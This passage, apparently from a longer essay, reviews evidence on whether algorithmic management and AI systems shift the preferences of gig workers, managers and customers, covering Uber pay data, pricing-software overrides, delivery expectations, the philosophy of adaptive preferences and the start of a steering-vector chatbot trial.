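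When Uber launched in Britain, the fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed 20%, later 25%. It began introducing dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, partly because of factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber's chief executive told investors that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. The remark shows that Uber intends to personalise offers, but Binns and colleagues did not test whether drivers who accept low offers then get lower ones.

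| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue after driver pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. An employment tribunal had ruled that waiting for a job counts as working time, while Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. Pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition but by only 3% on Uber's, which suggests that much of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

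These averages mix drivers who joined, left or stayed. Among the 114 drivers with records covering both years, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them ended up worse off. (The paper calls this a larger drop than the one among all drivers, which could be true only if these two figures ignore inflation.)

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, while its median share rose. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips. The researchers say this explains how its hourly revenue after driver pay could grow by 38% while its average share stayed the same.

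Binns and colleagues also asked whether drivers could still tell what a trip would pay. They trained models to predict pay from more than 60 features of a trip, including its distance, duration and time of day. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below zero. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers conclude that the knowledge drivers gained from experience may no longer be useful.

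Their other scores make this less certain. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data, so some old patterns apparently still held. Pay also became predictable again. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, so drivers could have formed fairly accurate new expectations within about a year.

Uber disputes the findings. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company said it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average share across the week had been stable for several years. The stable average is compatible with the study, which also puts the mean share at 25%.

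The researchers say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. The drivers were volunteers who had signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

The study measures what drivers earned, what Uber kept, how long drivers waited and how predictable their pay was, but not drivers' preferences. The researchers did not ask drivers before and after the change what they expected a trip to pay or the least they would accept. Acceptance records are not a substitute, because drivers may accept jobs they don't want for fear of losing future offers. In a workshop with 15 drivers, one said he turned down two jobs, got no more offers for a while, and wondered whether the system was ignoring him. He concluded, "I'd better accept whether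 it suits me or not".

### Do workers come to see lower pay as fair?

A worker can expect low pay without thinking it fair. Dubal, who spent several years on an ethnographic study of on-demand workers who were organising, writes that algorithmic wage discrimination produces "unsettling moral expectations about work and remuneration". Workers object largely to how firms set their pay. In one of Dubal's examples, cameras in Amazon delivery vans wrongly marked drivers down when other cars cut them off. Amazon pays the small firms that employ these drivers partly through bonuses that depend on such scores. The owner of one firm complained that Amazon said the cameras were for safety but used them to avoid paying. Dubal argues that correcting the errors would not be enough, because the pay system itself is unfair.

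Workers who had come to see the system's pay as fair would be unlikely to complain like this. But workers who organise are probably the most likely to have kept their old standards, so we can't tell from Dubal's study how many others have lowered theirs.

The drivers in Sharp's report reacted to falling pay in different ways. One had driven for Uber since 2016 and still judged offers by the old fares. Trips that used to pay £10 now paid £7 or £8, and he accepted only about 18% of the jobs he saw, so his expectations had apparently not fallen with his pay. Another accepted nearly every job, including ones he knew were not worth the cost, because he thought someone else would take them if he didn't. A lack of alternatives explains this better than lower expectations do. A third used to go out to earn a certain amount but said, "Now I am leaving it to fate." He seems to have stopped expecting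 any particular sum.

The driver who turned down most jobs also worked seven days a week, and said he had always made up for Uber's pay cuts by working longer hours. Income targeting could explain this, but so could standard theory. The theory predicts that people work less when pay falls temporarily, but after a lasting cut, a driver with loans to repay may have to work longer because he is poorer.

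No published study appears to measure the same workers' reservation wages, or their views of fair pay, before and after an algorithm changed what they earned. The closest work infers reservation wages from the hours drivers choose to work. *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, by Chen, Ding and colleagues, uses a large field experiment at Uber to estimate how reservation wages differ between drivers and vary over time. The study was designed to estimate how much drivers value flexible hours, and it did not test whether Uber's pay had changed the lowest pay any of them would accept.

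Chen, Luo and Yuan, in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a ride-hailing platform in a large Asian city whose algorithm favoured drivers who committed to certain hours. Those drivers earned about 8% more per hour than the rest. A driver who got used to the higher rate might start to refuse jobs that others would take, but the researchers had data only for December 2018, too short a period to show whether this happened.

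## Do the managers and customers change too?

Managers and customers are much closer than couriers to being the people these systems serve. Managers use the software to make their own decisions, and firms adjust it to keep customers ordering. By contrast, a platform that cuts a courier's pay is not trying to please her, so any change in what she accepts is a side effect. Managers and customers are therefore the natural groups to study to see if an AI system can change the preferences of the people it is meant to satisfy.

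### What managers report

In the OECD survey, which found these tools in most American and European firms, 60% of managers thought their decisions had improved, which they put down to having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy. The full OECD paper, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, reports that managers often thought the tools had improved their job satisfaction too.

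Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools also reported at least one problem with them. Some 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27% could not easily follow the software's logic, and 27% thought it did too little to protect workers' health. American managers commonly believed that the tools made decisions less biased, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or more bias.

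These answers come from a single round of interviews in the summer of 2024, so they can't show whether anyone's views had changed. The 60% figure is also ambiguous. A manager would say that her decisions had improved if her rotas now left fewer shifts uncovered, but also if she had started to judge rotas by whatever number the software displays.

American and European firms differ much more in what they use the software for than in whether they have it. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, sets out the survey's figures:

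| Use of software | US firms | Firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Show staff a performance leaderboard | 50% | 7% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |

American managers may have got used to letting software punish people, or they may have been more willing to allow it from the start. European law may also stop managers who would like to do the same. Stan writes that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. In its own summary, the OECD is more cautious about why some countries avoid these tools, and mentions the attitudes of firms and workers as well as the law. American managers were also the most likely to report concerns. This counts against the idea that heavy use makes managers stop minding, although managers who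 use more tools have more chances to see one go wrong.

A more recent European Commission survey covered small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies in the EU. Of these, 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 49% did not trust it for decisions about staff, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, present the two figures as a contradiction because employers are using tools they distrust.

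The 42% and 49% figures conflict less than they seem to. The 42% includes firms that use AI for any purpose, most commonly customer service. Of those firms, 36% used it to monitor performance and 30% used it for logistics, planning and staff scheduling, or about 15% and 13% of all the companies surveyed. Since 42% and 49% add up to less than 100%, the two groups may not overlap at all. Some firms probably belong to both, but companies said that only 2% of decisions were fully automated, so a manager who distrusts the software could still consult it and make the final decision.

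### When managers overrule the software

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets its managers overrule its pricing algorithm. Every week the algorithm chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then cut the price further, but they apply the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that tested whether these cuts helped.

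For the first, they took the half of the managers' price cuts that the company's forecasts rated worst, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. They sorted the products into groups of similar items and blocked the cuts in a random half of the groups for 15 days. Blocking raised prices by 30% and reduced sales by 65%, but it increased profit by 237%. (A percentage like the last one can get very large when the profit it starts from is small.)

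The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every price cut in the treatment group. Among products whose prices managers had tried to cut, revenue fell by 38% and profit showed no clear change. Blocking the cuts that the forecasts rated above average lowered profit, so the managers apparently knew something about those products that the algorithm didn't account for.

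Neither experiment could show whether the managers were changing. Each lasted about two weeks, and in the first, at least, managers did not know that anyone was blocking their price cuts. The overrides don't show why the managers made them, either. A manager might cut the price of a coat because she knows the style is going out of fashion, because she distrusts an algorithm whose workings she can't see (some managers told the researchers they did), or because she puts more weight than the algorithm does on clearing unsold coats. Her goal differs from the algorithm's only in the last case.

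Managers' own wants are easier to see when the software judges people. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers evaluated a hypothetical employee and could choose whether to use an algorithm's rating. About 60% used the rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Those who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. The managers still wanted to get on with their staff, and they were more likely to use the algorithm when its rating didn't conflict with that.

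Letting managers adjust the final score did not change how many used the low rating. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the share who used it to 63%. The researchers think this worked because managers felt they understood the calculation. That is a change in trust, which a few minutes with the software could produce without managers caring any less about their staff.

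### Does deference grow with use?

Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied one pharmaceutical company over fifteen years and found little sign that managers overrode their forecasting software less as they got used to it. At the start, managers believed that they made extensive use of the software, but they produced most of the forecasts by overriding it. The practice continued even though, according to an earlier version of the study, *Stability and Innovation in the Use of Forecasting Systems*, it took considerable effort and often made the forecasts less accurate. However, a company's habits can last while its staff change, so its records may not show how any one manager's choices changed over time.

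How a firm designs the tool may matter more than how long people have used it. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. On average, the workers were reluctant to follow the advice, but they became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account.

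The best evidence on whether managers begin to value what the system measures comes from the fashion chain Zara. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast-fashion retailer* (2012) reports a field experiment in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores, in which software for choosing clearance prices raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara's managers therefore had good reason to trust the software, but *Believing in Analytics*, a study of seven clearance campaigns by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, found that they often overrode it. IESE, the Spanish business school where one of the two researchers works, says most managers were more likely to deviate from the software's recommendations when they had too many to check.

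Zara then changed managers' screens to show how much revenue they had brought in and to make that figure easier to interpret. Managers followed the recommendations more, especially those who had overridden them most. Zara achieved this without structurally changing how it calculated the prices, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. In countries where the company owned the stores, managers had already begun to consider one of the new measures before it appeared on the screen, and they followed the recommendations only slightly more after the change.

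Managers' choices moved towards the number the software displayed. But Zara's managers presumably wanted revenue from the start, since clearance sales exist to bring it in. The new display may just have convinced them that the recommendations worked. It may also have made revenue matter more to them than other things they used to care about.

Suppose a manager at a clothing chain used to judge a clearance sale by how much money it made and whether the shops still looked presentable at the end. Her software reports only the money. After two years, she accepts almost every price it recommends. If she does this because its prices have beaten her own guesses, she would go back to her own judgement after a run of bad recommendations, and messy shops would still bother her. If her standard has changed, the state of the shops no longer affects whether she thinks the sale went well, and when the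 software fails, she just looks for a better way to make money from the sale.

Her acceptance rate would be the same either way. To tell the difference, a researcher could show her the revenue and shop photographs from ten past sales and ask her to rank the sales, then repeat the test with the same ten two years after she gets the software. None of these studies ran a test like this. Even the Zara research, which covers several seasons, recorded the prices managers chose but not what they considered a good season.

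### What customers measure service against

Customers might get used to fast service the way couriers get used to a fee. *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform* (Mao, Ming and colleagues, 2019) analysed 40,786 orders from a platform in Hangzhou, China, over two months in 2015. For most orders, it measured how early or late the food was against the platform's own estimated arrival time. For meals that were already early, arriving another 10 minutes earlier was associated with 0.74 more orders a month from that customer, while for meals that were already late, another 10 minutes of delay was associated with 2.70 fewer.

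One study suggests that customers mind a late meal more than three times as much as they appreciate an early one. It was not an experiment, but the researchers tried to correct for other differences between orders. *The Effect of Delivery Time on Repurchase Behavior in Quick Commerce* (Harter, Stich and Spann, 2024) found a similar imbalance at a food delivery service in Western Europe, where each extra minute early or late mattered less than the one before.

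If people judge service against an estimate, whoever supplies the estimate can change their satisfaction without changing the service. *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this at a city hospital. The researchers built a machine-learning tool that predicted each patient's wait. Some patients heard the median prediction, which about half of waits should exceed. Others heard a longer estimate, which only about 30% or 10% of waits should exceed. The median had no effect on satisfaction. Both longer estimates raised it, but the 30% estimate raised it more than the 10% one, probably because a very long estimate is itself discouraging. Satisfaction could have risen without any change in how much patients wanted a short wait.

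Estimates can also affect what people will tolerate. *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time* found that each minute callers spent on hold beyond the announced wait raised the rate at which they hung up by up to 52%. Yu, Allon and Bassamboo (2017) found that announcements at a call centre affected how much callers minded waiting, as well as how long they expected to wait. A change in how much they minded would be closer to a change in what they wanted. But the researchers inferred it from callers' behaviour using a statistical model, and under different assumptions, beliefs alone might account for the same behaviour.

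### Do customers become more demanding?

Faster delivery brings in more orders. *The Value of Rapid Delivery in Omnichannel Retailing* (Fisher, Gallino and Xu, 2019) studies an American clothing retailer that opened a distribution centre to the benefit of customers in western states, where deliveries had typically taken seven working days and now arrived sooner. The retailer did not announce the change, but online sales in those states rose by 1.45% for each day saved, and the effect built up gradually. The American Marketing Association's *Is Faster Delivery Worth It for Your Firm's Bottom Line?* adds that customers with little experience of the online shop responded sooner than experienced ones. This looks like learning, since regular customers already had a firm idea of how slow the shop was and so took longer to notice that it had improved.

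Promising faster delivery raises sales even when the parcel arrives no sooner. In *Sooner or Later?*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021) changed only the delivery estimates on the website of Collage.com, an online retailer. Promising delivery a day sooner raised sales by 0.73%, and promising it a day later lowered them by a similar amount. But overly ambitious promises led to more returns and made customers less likely to come back, apparently because they had believed the estimates and held the company to them.

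Columbia Business School describes a study in which delivering one day faster raised demand by 1.98% on average, about as much as a 3.14% price cut. But the researchers concluded that shoppers don't need every product sooner and mainly want retailers to speed up the slow ones. Consistent delivery may also make customers more forgiving. *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* found that customers whose past deliveries had been consistent reacted less to a single early or late one.

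Hardly any of this research follows the same customers for long enough to see their standards rise. *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements* comes closest. It uses calls to two call centres of an Israeli bank to estimate each caller's benchmark, the wait they treated as normal, and allows it to change from one call to the next. On waits of 90 seconds or more, callers minded waiting beyond their benchmark more than they valued getting through early. The benchmarks changed with experience, which fits the idea that people get used to the service they receive. However, the researchers had to infer the benchmarks from when callers hung up, because nobody asked the callers what they expected.

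A better test would be to take fast service away. Mao and colleagues cite research estimating that Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, would lose 14.56% of its sales without SF Express, a high-quality delivery company. That shows how much customers value good delivery, but not that getting it made them more demanding. To test that, researchers would have to give the same slow service to people who were used to SF Express and to similar people who had never used it, and see whether the first group bought less.

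## Have preferences changed, or only knowledge and options?

Researchers had only the behaviour of the Israeli bank's callers to go on. Workers talk about their jobs, but what they say can be just as hard to interpret. In the Green European Journal's *Gigification*, Shaf Hussain, a food courier in London, says that the gig economy is "zero rights and zero protection", but also says, "I don't think I'll ever be able to work for someone again."

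The second remark sounds as if the app changed what he wanted, but he may have disliked bosses all along and only learned from the app that he could earn a living without one. Couriers who missed having a boss may have quit before a journalist could meet them. Hussain's other options may be worse, or he may think independence is a fair trade for the missing rights. He may also have wanted his choices to sound sensible to an interviewer.

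Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts something that a changed want does not.

| Why a worker accepts the system | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| She has learned how it works | Newcomers who get the same information choose as she does |
| People who disliked it have left | Nobody's own answers have changed, and the leavers still dislike it |
| She has few alternatives | She leaves as soon as a better job comes along |
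| It is a fair bargain | She would have taken the same terms on her first day |
| She is saying what seems safe or expected | Her answers depend on who asks, but her choices don't |
| She has come to want different things | Given her old options and the same information, she chooses differently than before |

### Learning which jobs to take

On one American delivery platform, experienced workers follow the algorithm's suggestions less than newcomers do. We would expect the opposite if working under an algorithm made people want what it suggests. *Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) analysed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 workers on the platform completed in New York City in a year. The workers pick up goods from shops and deliver them. Unlike most ride-hailing drivers, they can browse all the available orders in their area and see the estimated pay, items and locations. The platform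 recommends some orders, but workers can take any order they like.

For each order a worker took, the researchers looked at the other orders available in the previous hour. Their model gives every order a score V, which depends on features such as whether the platform recommended it and how well the worker knows the shop. The probability that the worker picks an order is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the orders on offer. For example, if a recommendation added 0.5 to the score, the worker would be about 1.65 times as likely to choose a recommended order as an otherwise identical one.

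Among workers who completed at least 129 orders during the year, recommendations strongly influenced choices over the first 53 orders. After that, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These workers also tended to choose shops they already knew.

Workers leaving can't easily explain this drop, because the comparison follows a group who all kept working. Leaving might even have hidden the drop in a simple comparison of newcomers and veterans. In their first dozen orders, workers who went on to complete fewer than 129 orders had mostly followed recommendations less than those who completed more, so the veterans would have looked more obedient than experience had made them.

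The most experienced workers did accept more of the platform's ready-made bundles, which pair two similar orders for one trip. Jiang and Sinchaisri suggest that workers can judge a bundle by its visible details, while the value of a recommendation depends more on personal fit. If so, workers learned which of the platform's tools were useful.

The researchers also suggest that workers' preferences may have evolved, and their data can't rule that out. A worker might skip a recommended order because she now knows that the shop has slow checkouts, or because she has come to dislike big shops. The data also don't record changes to the algorithm or the app, so the recommendations may have got worse. A platform could test the learning explanation by telling randomly chosen newcomers how long each shop usually takes. If they then chose like veterans, knowledge would account for the difference.

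### Who is left to ask

Suppose half of 100 new couriers rate the job 8 out of 10 and the other half rate it 4, for an average of 6. If only 40 of the satisfied couriers and 10 of the dissatisfied ones are still working a year later, the average rises to 7.2 even though nobody has changed their rating.

Fisher (2023), in *Worker Welfare in the Gig Economy*, found signs of this kind of sorting among couriers who deliver food by motorcycle in the UK. The data came from a vehicle insurer that receives delivery records from the six largest platforms, so Fisher could follow couriers from one app to another. Couriers chose between a fixed premium, which is cheaper for people who work long hours, and a variable one, which is cheaper for people who work short hours. Their choice is therefore evidence of how much they expected to work.

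About a quarter of couriers chose a policy that cost them more than the alternative, given the hours they ended up working. Those who had overestimated their hours later cut them and quit sooner. Those who had underestimated their hours worked more at first and stayed longer. In a survey, the couriers who had overestimated their hours were also the most likely to say that gig work had disappointed them.

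Fisher used these patterns to estimate what the work was worth to each kind of courier. By this estimate, 45% of each new cohort would not have started if they had judged the job correctly, and these couriers lose an average of £1,183 over their time in the job compared with their next best alternative. But only one in six of the couriers working at any given time is worse off for doing the job, largely because disappointed couriers tend to leave.

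The model can't show whether the leavers' preferences changed. It assumes that, apart from random shocks, each courier has a true valuation of the work and gradually discovers it. A courier who loved riding in June and was sick of it by November could look the same in the records as one who had misjudged it from the start. The survey answers support the second explanation, but people may misremember what they expected.

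### Sour grapes

Leaving is harder for someone with nowhere else to go. She may think £4 is poor pay and take it anyway, or she may stop wanting more because she can't have it. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" for the second response.

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster asks in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) why people's wants should be the standard of justice if people adjust them to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

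Elster's fox changes his mind unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that such preferences are a problem for autonomy because the person can't be aware of the true explanation for what she wants. By contrast, a courier who deliberately lowers her hopes to be happier knows what she is doing and why.

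Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) belongs to the capability approach, whose theorists judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. They argue that people are entitled to certain capabilities even if they are satisfied without them. If protection during illness is one of these, a courier's contentment without sick pay does not settle whether she should have it.

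Serene Khader proposed another definition of adaptive preferences in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about women living in poverty and oppression. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader denies that such preferences have to be unconscious or irrational. She also rejects the view, which she attributes to Nussbaum and others, that people with adaptive preferences generally fail to want what is good for them. In Khader's account, they may fail to want it in one part of life and fight for it in another.

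Unlike Elster's definition, Khader's includes a moral judgement. If the app has made a courier happy to work for £4, that is an induced preference shift, but the new preference is adaptive in Khader's sense only if working on those terms is incompatible with a minimally good life.

### Is it disrespectful to call a preference adaptive?

A courier who says he likes having no boss could reasonably be annoyed if a researcher replied that he only thinks so. People in insecure jobs already have little influence over their conditions, and the claim that their preferences have adapted to those conditions can give outsiders a reason to ignore them. The claim can also become impossible to refute if researchers treat contentment as evidence of adaptation and discontent as evidence of suffering.

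Khader answers the charge of disrespect by treating people as making reasonable choices from poor options, and by working out with them what would be better. She warns against "psychologizing the structural", or treating a choice someone makes under constraint as her preference all things considered. The reviewer thinks Khader should go further, because if someone is just making the best of a bad situation, nothing is wrong with her preference and there seems little reason to call it adaptive.

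Baber (2017) makes a related point in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, that poor women in the Global South may not desire better conditions but still prefer them. Similarly, a courier might have stopped thinking about sick pay years ago and still choose a job that offers it over one that doesn't. Respecting her preferences would then be a reason to improve her job. We can also say that a worker's contentment is a poor guide to what she is owed without calling her irrational, since it may be sensible to stop thinking about something she can't get.

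Saying in advance what would count against the label makes it testable. Suppose someone hands the fox a ladder. If he eats the grapes at once, he probably wanted them all along and only said that they were sour. If he refuses at first but eats them after they have been within reach for a while, his preferences had probably adapted. If he tries several bunches and still leaves the rest, he may just not like grapes. To be testable, Khader's third condition also needs a time limit, because otherwise someone could always claim that a person who keeps her preference needs more persuading.

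### Do workers with few options want less?

*Entry Motivations Shape Preferences for Social Protection Among Platform Workers* (Kowalik, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 delivery, taxi and cleaning workers in Germany, Italy and Poland. Those with the fewest options cared most about the benefits they couldn't get, which is the opposite of what we would expect if workers reacted to missing benefits the way the fox reacts to the grapes.

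The researchers asked why each person had started platform work. They counted a lack of other jobs and a loss of household income as push factors. They counted four other answers, such as flexible hours and liking this kind of job, as pull factors, and gave each half the weight because there were twice as many of them. Someone who gave one push factor and one pull factor scored 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers classed anyone who scored above zero as pushed, which was 29% of the sample.

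Each worker then chose five times between two job offers and their current situation. The offers differed in whether they included sick pay and paid holiday, and in how much of the worker's earnings they would cost, from nothing to 15%. Willingness to pay for a benefit is the amount it adds to an offer's appeal divided by the amount each 1% of lost earnings takes away. If sick pay added 0.28 and each 1% loss took away 0.1, the worker would give up 2.8% of their earnings for it.

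That was in fact the average for pushed workers, who would also give up 3.8% for paid holiday. Workers who were attracted to the job would give up 1.4% for holiday and no statistically detectable amount for sick pay. Across the whole sample, people who lacked these benefits tended to value them more than people who had them. Pushed workers also worked about eight hours a week more than the others and were 12 percentage points less likely to be satisfied. They seem to be putting up with the job while still wanting a better one, as you would expect if they lacked alternatives.

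The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether pushed workers wanted these benefits even more when they started. They also depend more on platform income, which makes sick pay worth more to them. Workers recalled their reasons for starting, and those who now dislike the job may be more likely to remember having had no choice. The job offers they chose between were hypothetical, although the researchers argue that people who often switch platforms are used to comparing offers.

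Workers also vary widely around the averages. About 36% of pushed workers would give up nothing for sick pay, compared with about half of the others. Some of the workers who would give up nothing may have talked themselves out of wanting sick pay, but others may rarely fall ill or already have it.

### A good deal compared with what?

Many workers may accept platform work because it is better than their alternatives. Economists measure this as the worker's surplus, which is how much more the work is worth to her than her next best alternative. Fisher's ideal measure is the smallest payment a courier would accept to stay off the apps. Since running that test isn't feasible, Fisher inferred couriers' alternatives from the point at which disappointed ones quit. The surplus averaged £1,066 a month, about a third of the average UK employee's income. More than half of the total went to people who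 did less than 60 hours of gig work a month.

*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) finds that online freelancers gain too. It studies about 170,000 hourly jobs on a platform where freelancers bid for work by naming their own wage. Each hour of work produced a surplus of about $4.24 for the worker and employer together, of which the worker got $1.97, or 46%. Competition did not drive the worker's share to zero, even though about 16,600 people applied for jobs in a typical month and only 1,100 were hired, because employers considered an average of just 18 applicants per job and did not see workers as interchangeable.

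Those records date from 2008 to 2010, when the platform did not use algorithmic recommendations for matching. In a 2023 survey of 113 workers, the reported markups over costs were close to the model's estimate, which suggests that the result still holds. It is less clear that the result applies to couriers, who can't set their own prices.

If surpluses are this large, many workers could accept the apps without any change in what they want. But a large surplus does not show that the bargain is fair. Suppose gig work is worth £1,500 a month to a courier and her next best option, a café job, is worth £500, so her surplus is £1,000. If the café closes and her next best option is now worth £200, her surplus rises to £1,300, although the app has not improved. Fisher notes that many couriers speak English as a second language, which may limit their alternatives.

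*Gig Work, Planning Agency, and the Relevance of Outside Options* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that a person's outside options are critical to judging platform work. Gig work shifts risk onto workers, but higher hourly pay or greater flexibility could in principle compensate them for it. If that compensation is too low, a worker with a decent alternative can refuse the work, but one without may have to accept it.

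A fair bargain also explains why someone accepts a job, but it is a weaker explanation of why she changed her mind about it. There is no change to explain if she would have gladly taken the terms on her first day, but if she refused them then and accepts them now, something other than their fairness must have changed.

### What people tell researchers about AI managers

Most people have never had an AI manager, so researchers often give people vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations) and ask how they would react. The answers tend to be negative. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) reports a survey of 488 people in the UK in which 66% disapproved of AI replacing human managers, about twice the share who disapproved of AI as an assistant or a co-worker.

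Case studies of people who already work under such systems are often more positive. Dong and colleagues argue that the two methods are biased in opposite directions, so this difference may not mean that workers come to like AI managers once they have them. Vignettes probably overstate dislike, because people are bad at predicting their feelings, underestimate how well they will adapt, and get much of what they know about AI managers from negative news stories. They may also answer an easier question, such as how they feel today about giving up a human manager.

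Case studies probably understate how much workers dislike the system. Workers who fear for their jobs may praise it because they think their employer will see their answers. The workers have also chosen to join or stay, and there is usually no comparable group with human managers. The gap between the two kinds of study could therefore appear even if no worker's preferences had changed. Some of the gap may still be real adaptation, since people fail to foresee how they will adapt.

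Dong and colleagues propose field experiments on online labour markets, where researchers can hire people for real tasks and assign their managers at random. In a pilot on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 504 workers took a 100-question personality test and would get a $1.30 bonus if their manager judged that they had taken it seriously. The researchers told some workers that the manager was an algorithm and others that it was a researcher. The next day 363 came back for the result, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for about half. Workers who had taken the test seriously but were denied the bonus thought this unfair, though no more so when the manager was an algorithm. The workers told they had an algorithmic manager also did not differ significantly from the others in performance, motivation or willingness to do a similar task again.

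This result falls between the pessimistic vignettes and the optimistic case studies. But the test took about 15 minutes, so the pilot could compare only first reactions. The pilot also recruited people who already got work through a platform and may have been used to software evaluating them.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

A longer field experiment could show much more. Suppose a delivery company plans to replace its human dispatchers in 40 towns with software. It could choose the order of the towns by lottery and make the last ones wait 18 months. Couriers in the waiting towns would provide a baseline without the software, because a rise in rents or a mild winter should affect them and the couriers in the other towns alike. The lottery should assign whole towns rather than districts, since software in one district could change waiting times or drive out a rival firm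 in the next.

Before the company announces the switch, outside researchers would record each courier's choices from a fixed menu of jobs, her pay forecasts and the lowest fee she would accept. Cameron's repeat interviews, by contrast, began when drivers were already working. The researchers would repeat the measurements every three months without sharing the answers with the company. They would keep paying couriers who quit to take part, because if the choosiest couriers left the study, the average minimum fee would fall even if nobody had lowered theirs.

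Say that couriers everywhere start with an average minimum of £5. After a year the average is £4 in the towns with the software and £4.60 in the towns still waiting for it. The software would then account for 60p of the £1 fall, but not necessarily by changing what couriers want.

To find out, the researchers would offer randomly chosen couriers in both groups of towns two months of guaranteed shifts with a human dispatcher at the old rates, before the last towns switch. They would tell other couriers what each kind of job really earns per hour, and give a third set both the shifts and the information. If the shifts alone closed the 60p gap within days, a lack of alternatives would be the likely cause. If the information alone closed it, couriers in the two groups of towns would have differed mainly in what they knew. A gap that closed slowly would suggest that expectations or wants had adapted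 and were now adjusting back.

If part of the gap remained even with both, the fixed menu would help show whether the couriers' wants had changed or only their expectations. The menu could offer someone like Hussain a job with the same pay, sick leave and a human boss. If he would have taken that job before he joined the app, but now turned it down knowing just as much about both jobs, his wants would have changed.

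## What do randomised trials of AI assistants show?

The 40-town experiment would need a cooperative delivery company and at least 18 months. AI assistants are much easier to study because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots. If people who got a friendly chatbot end up different from people who got a formal one, the reason can't be that sociable people picked the friendly one. But researchers still can't tell from random assignment alone whether a chatbot changed what people want or only what they know about chatbots.

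### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. The trials examined how people respond over time to "relationship-seeking" AI, meaning a chatbot that jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user.

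Researchers could simply instruct a chatbot to be friendly, but then a user could ask it to stop. Kirk's team changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in a series of layers. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached, the researchers trained an extra list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. If h is the model's own list and v is the steering vector, the steered model carries on from

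h + λv

where λ sets the dose. The trials used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. In a separate test, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its replies stayed almost as coherent.

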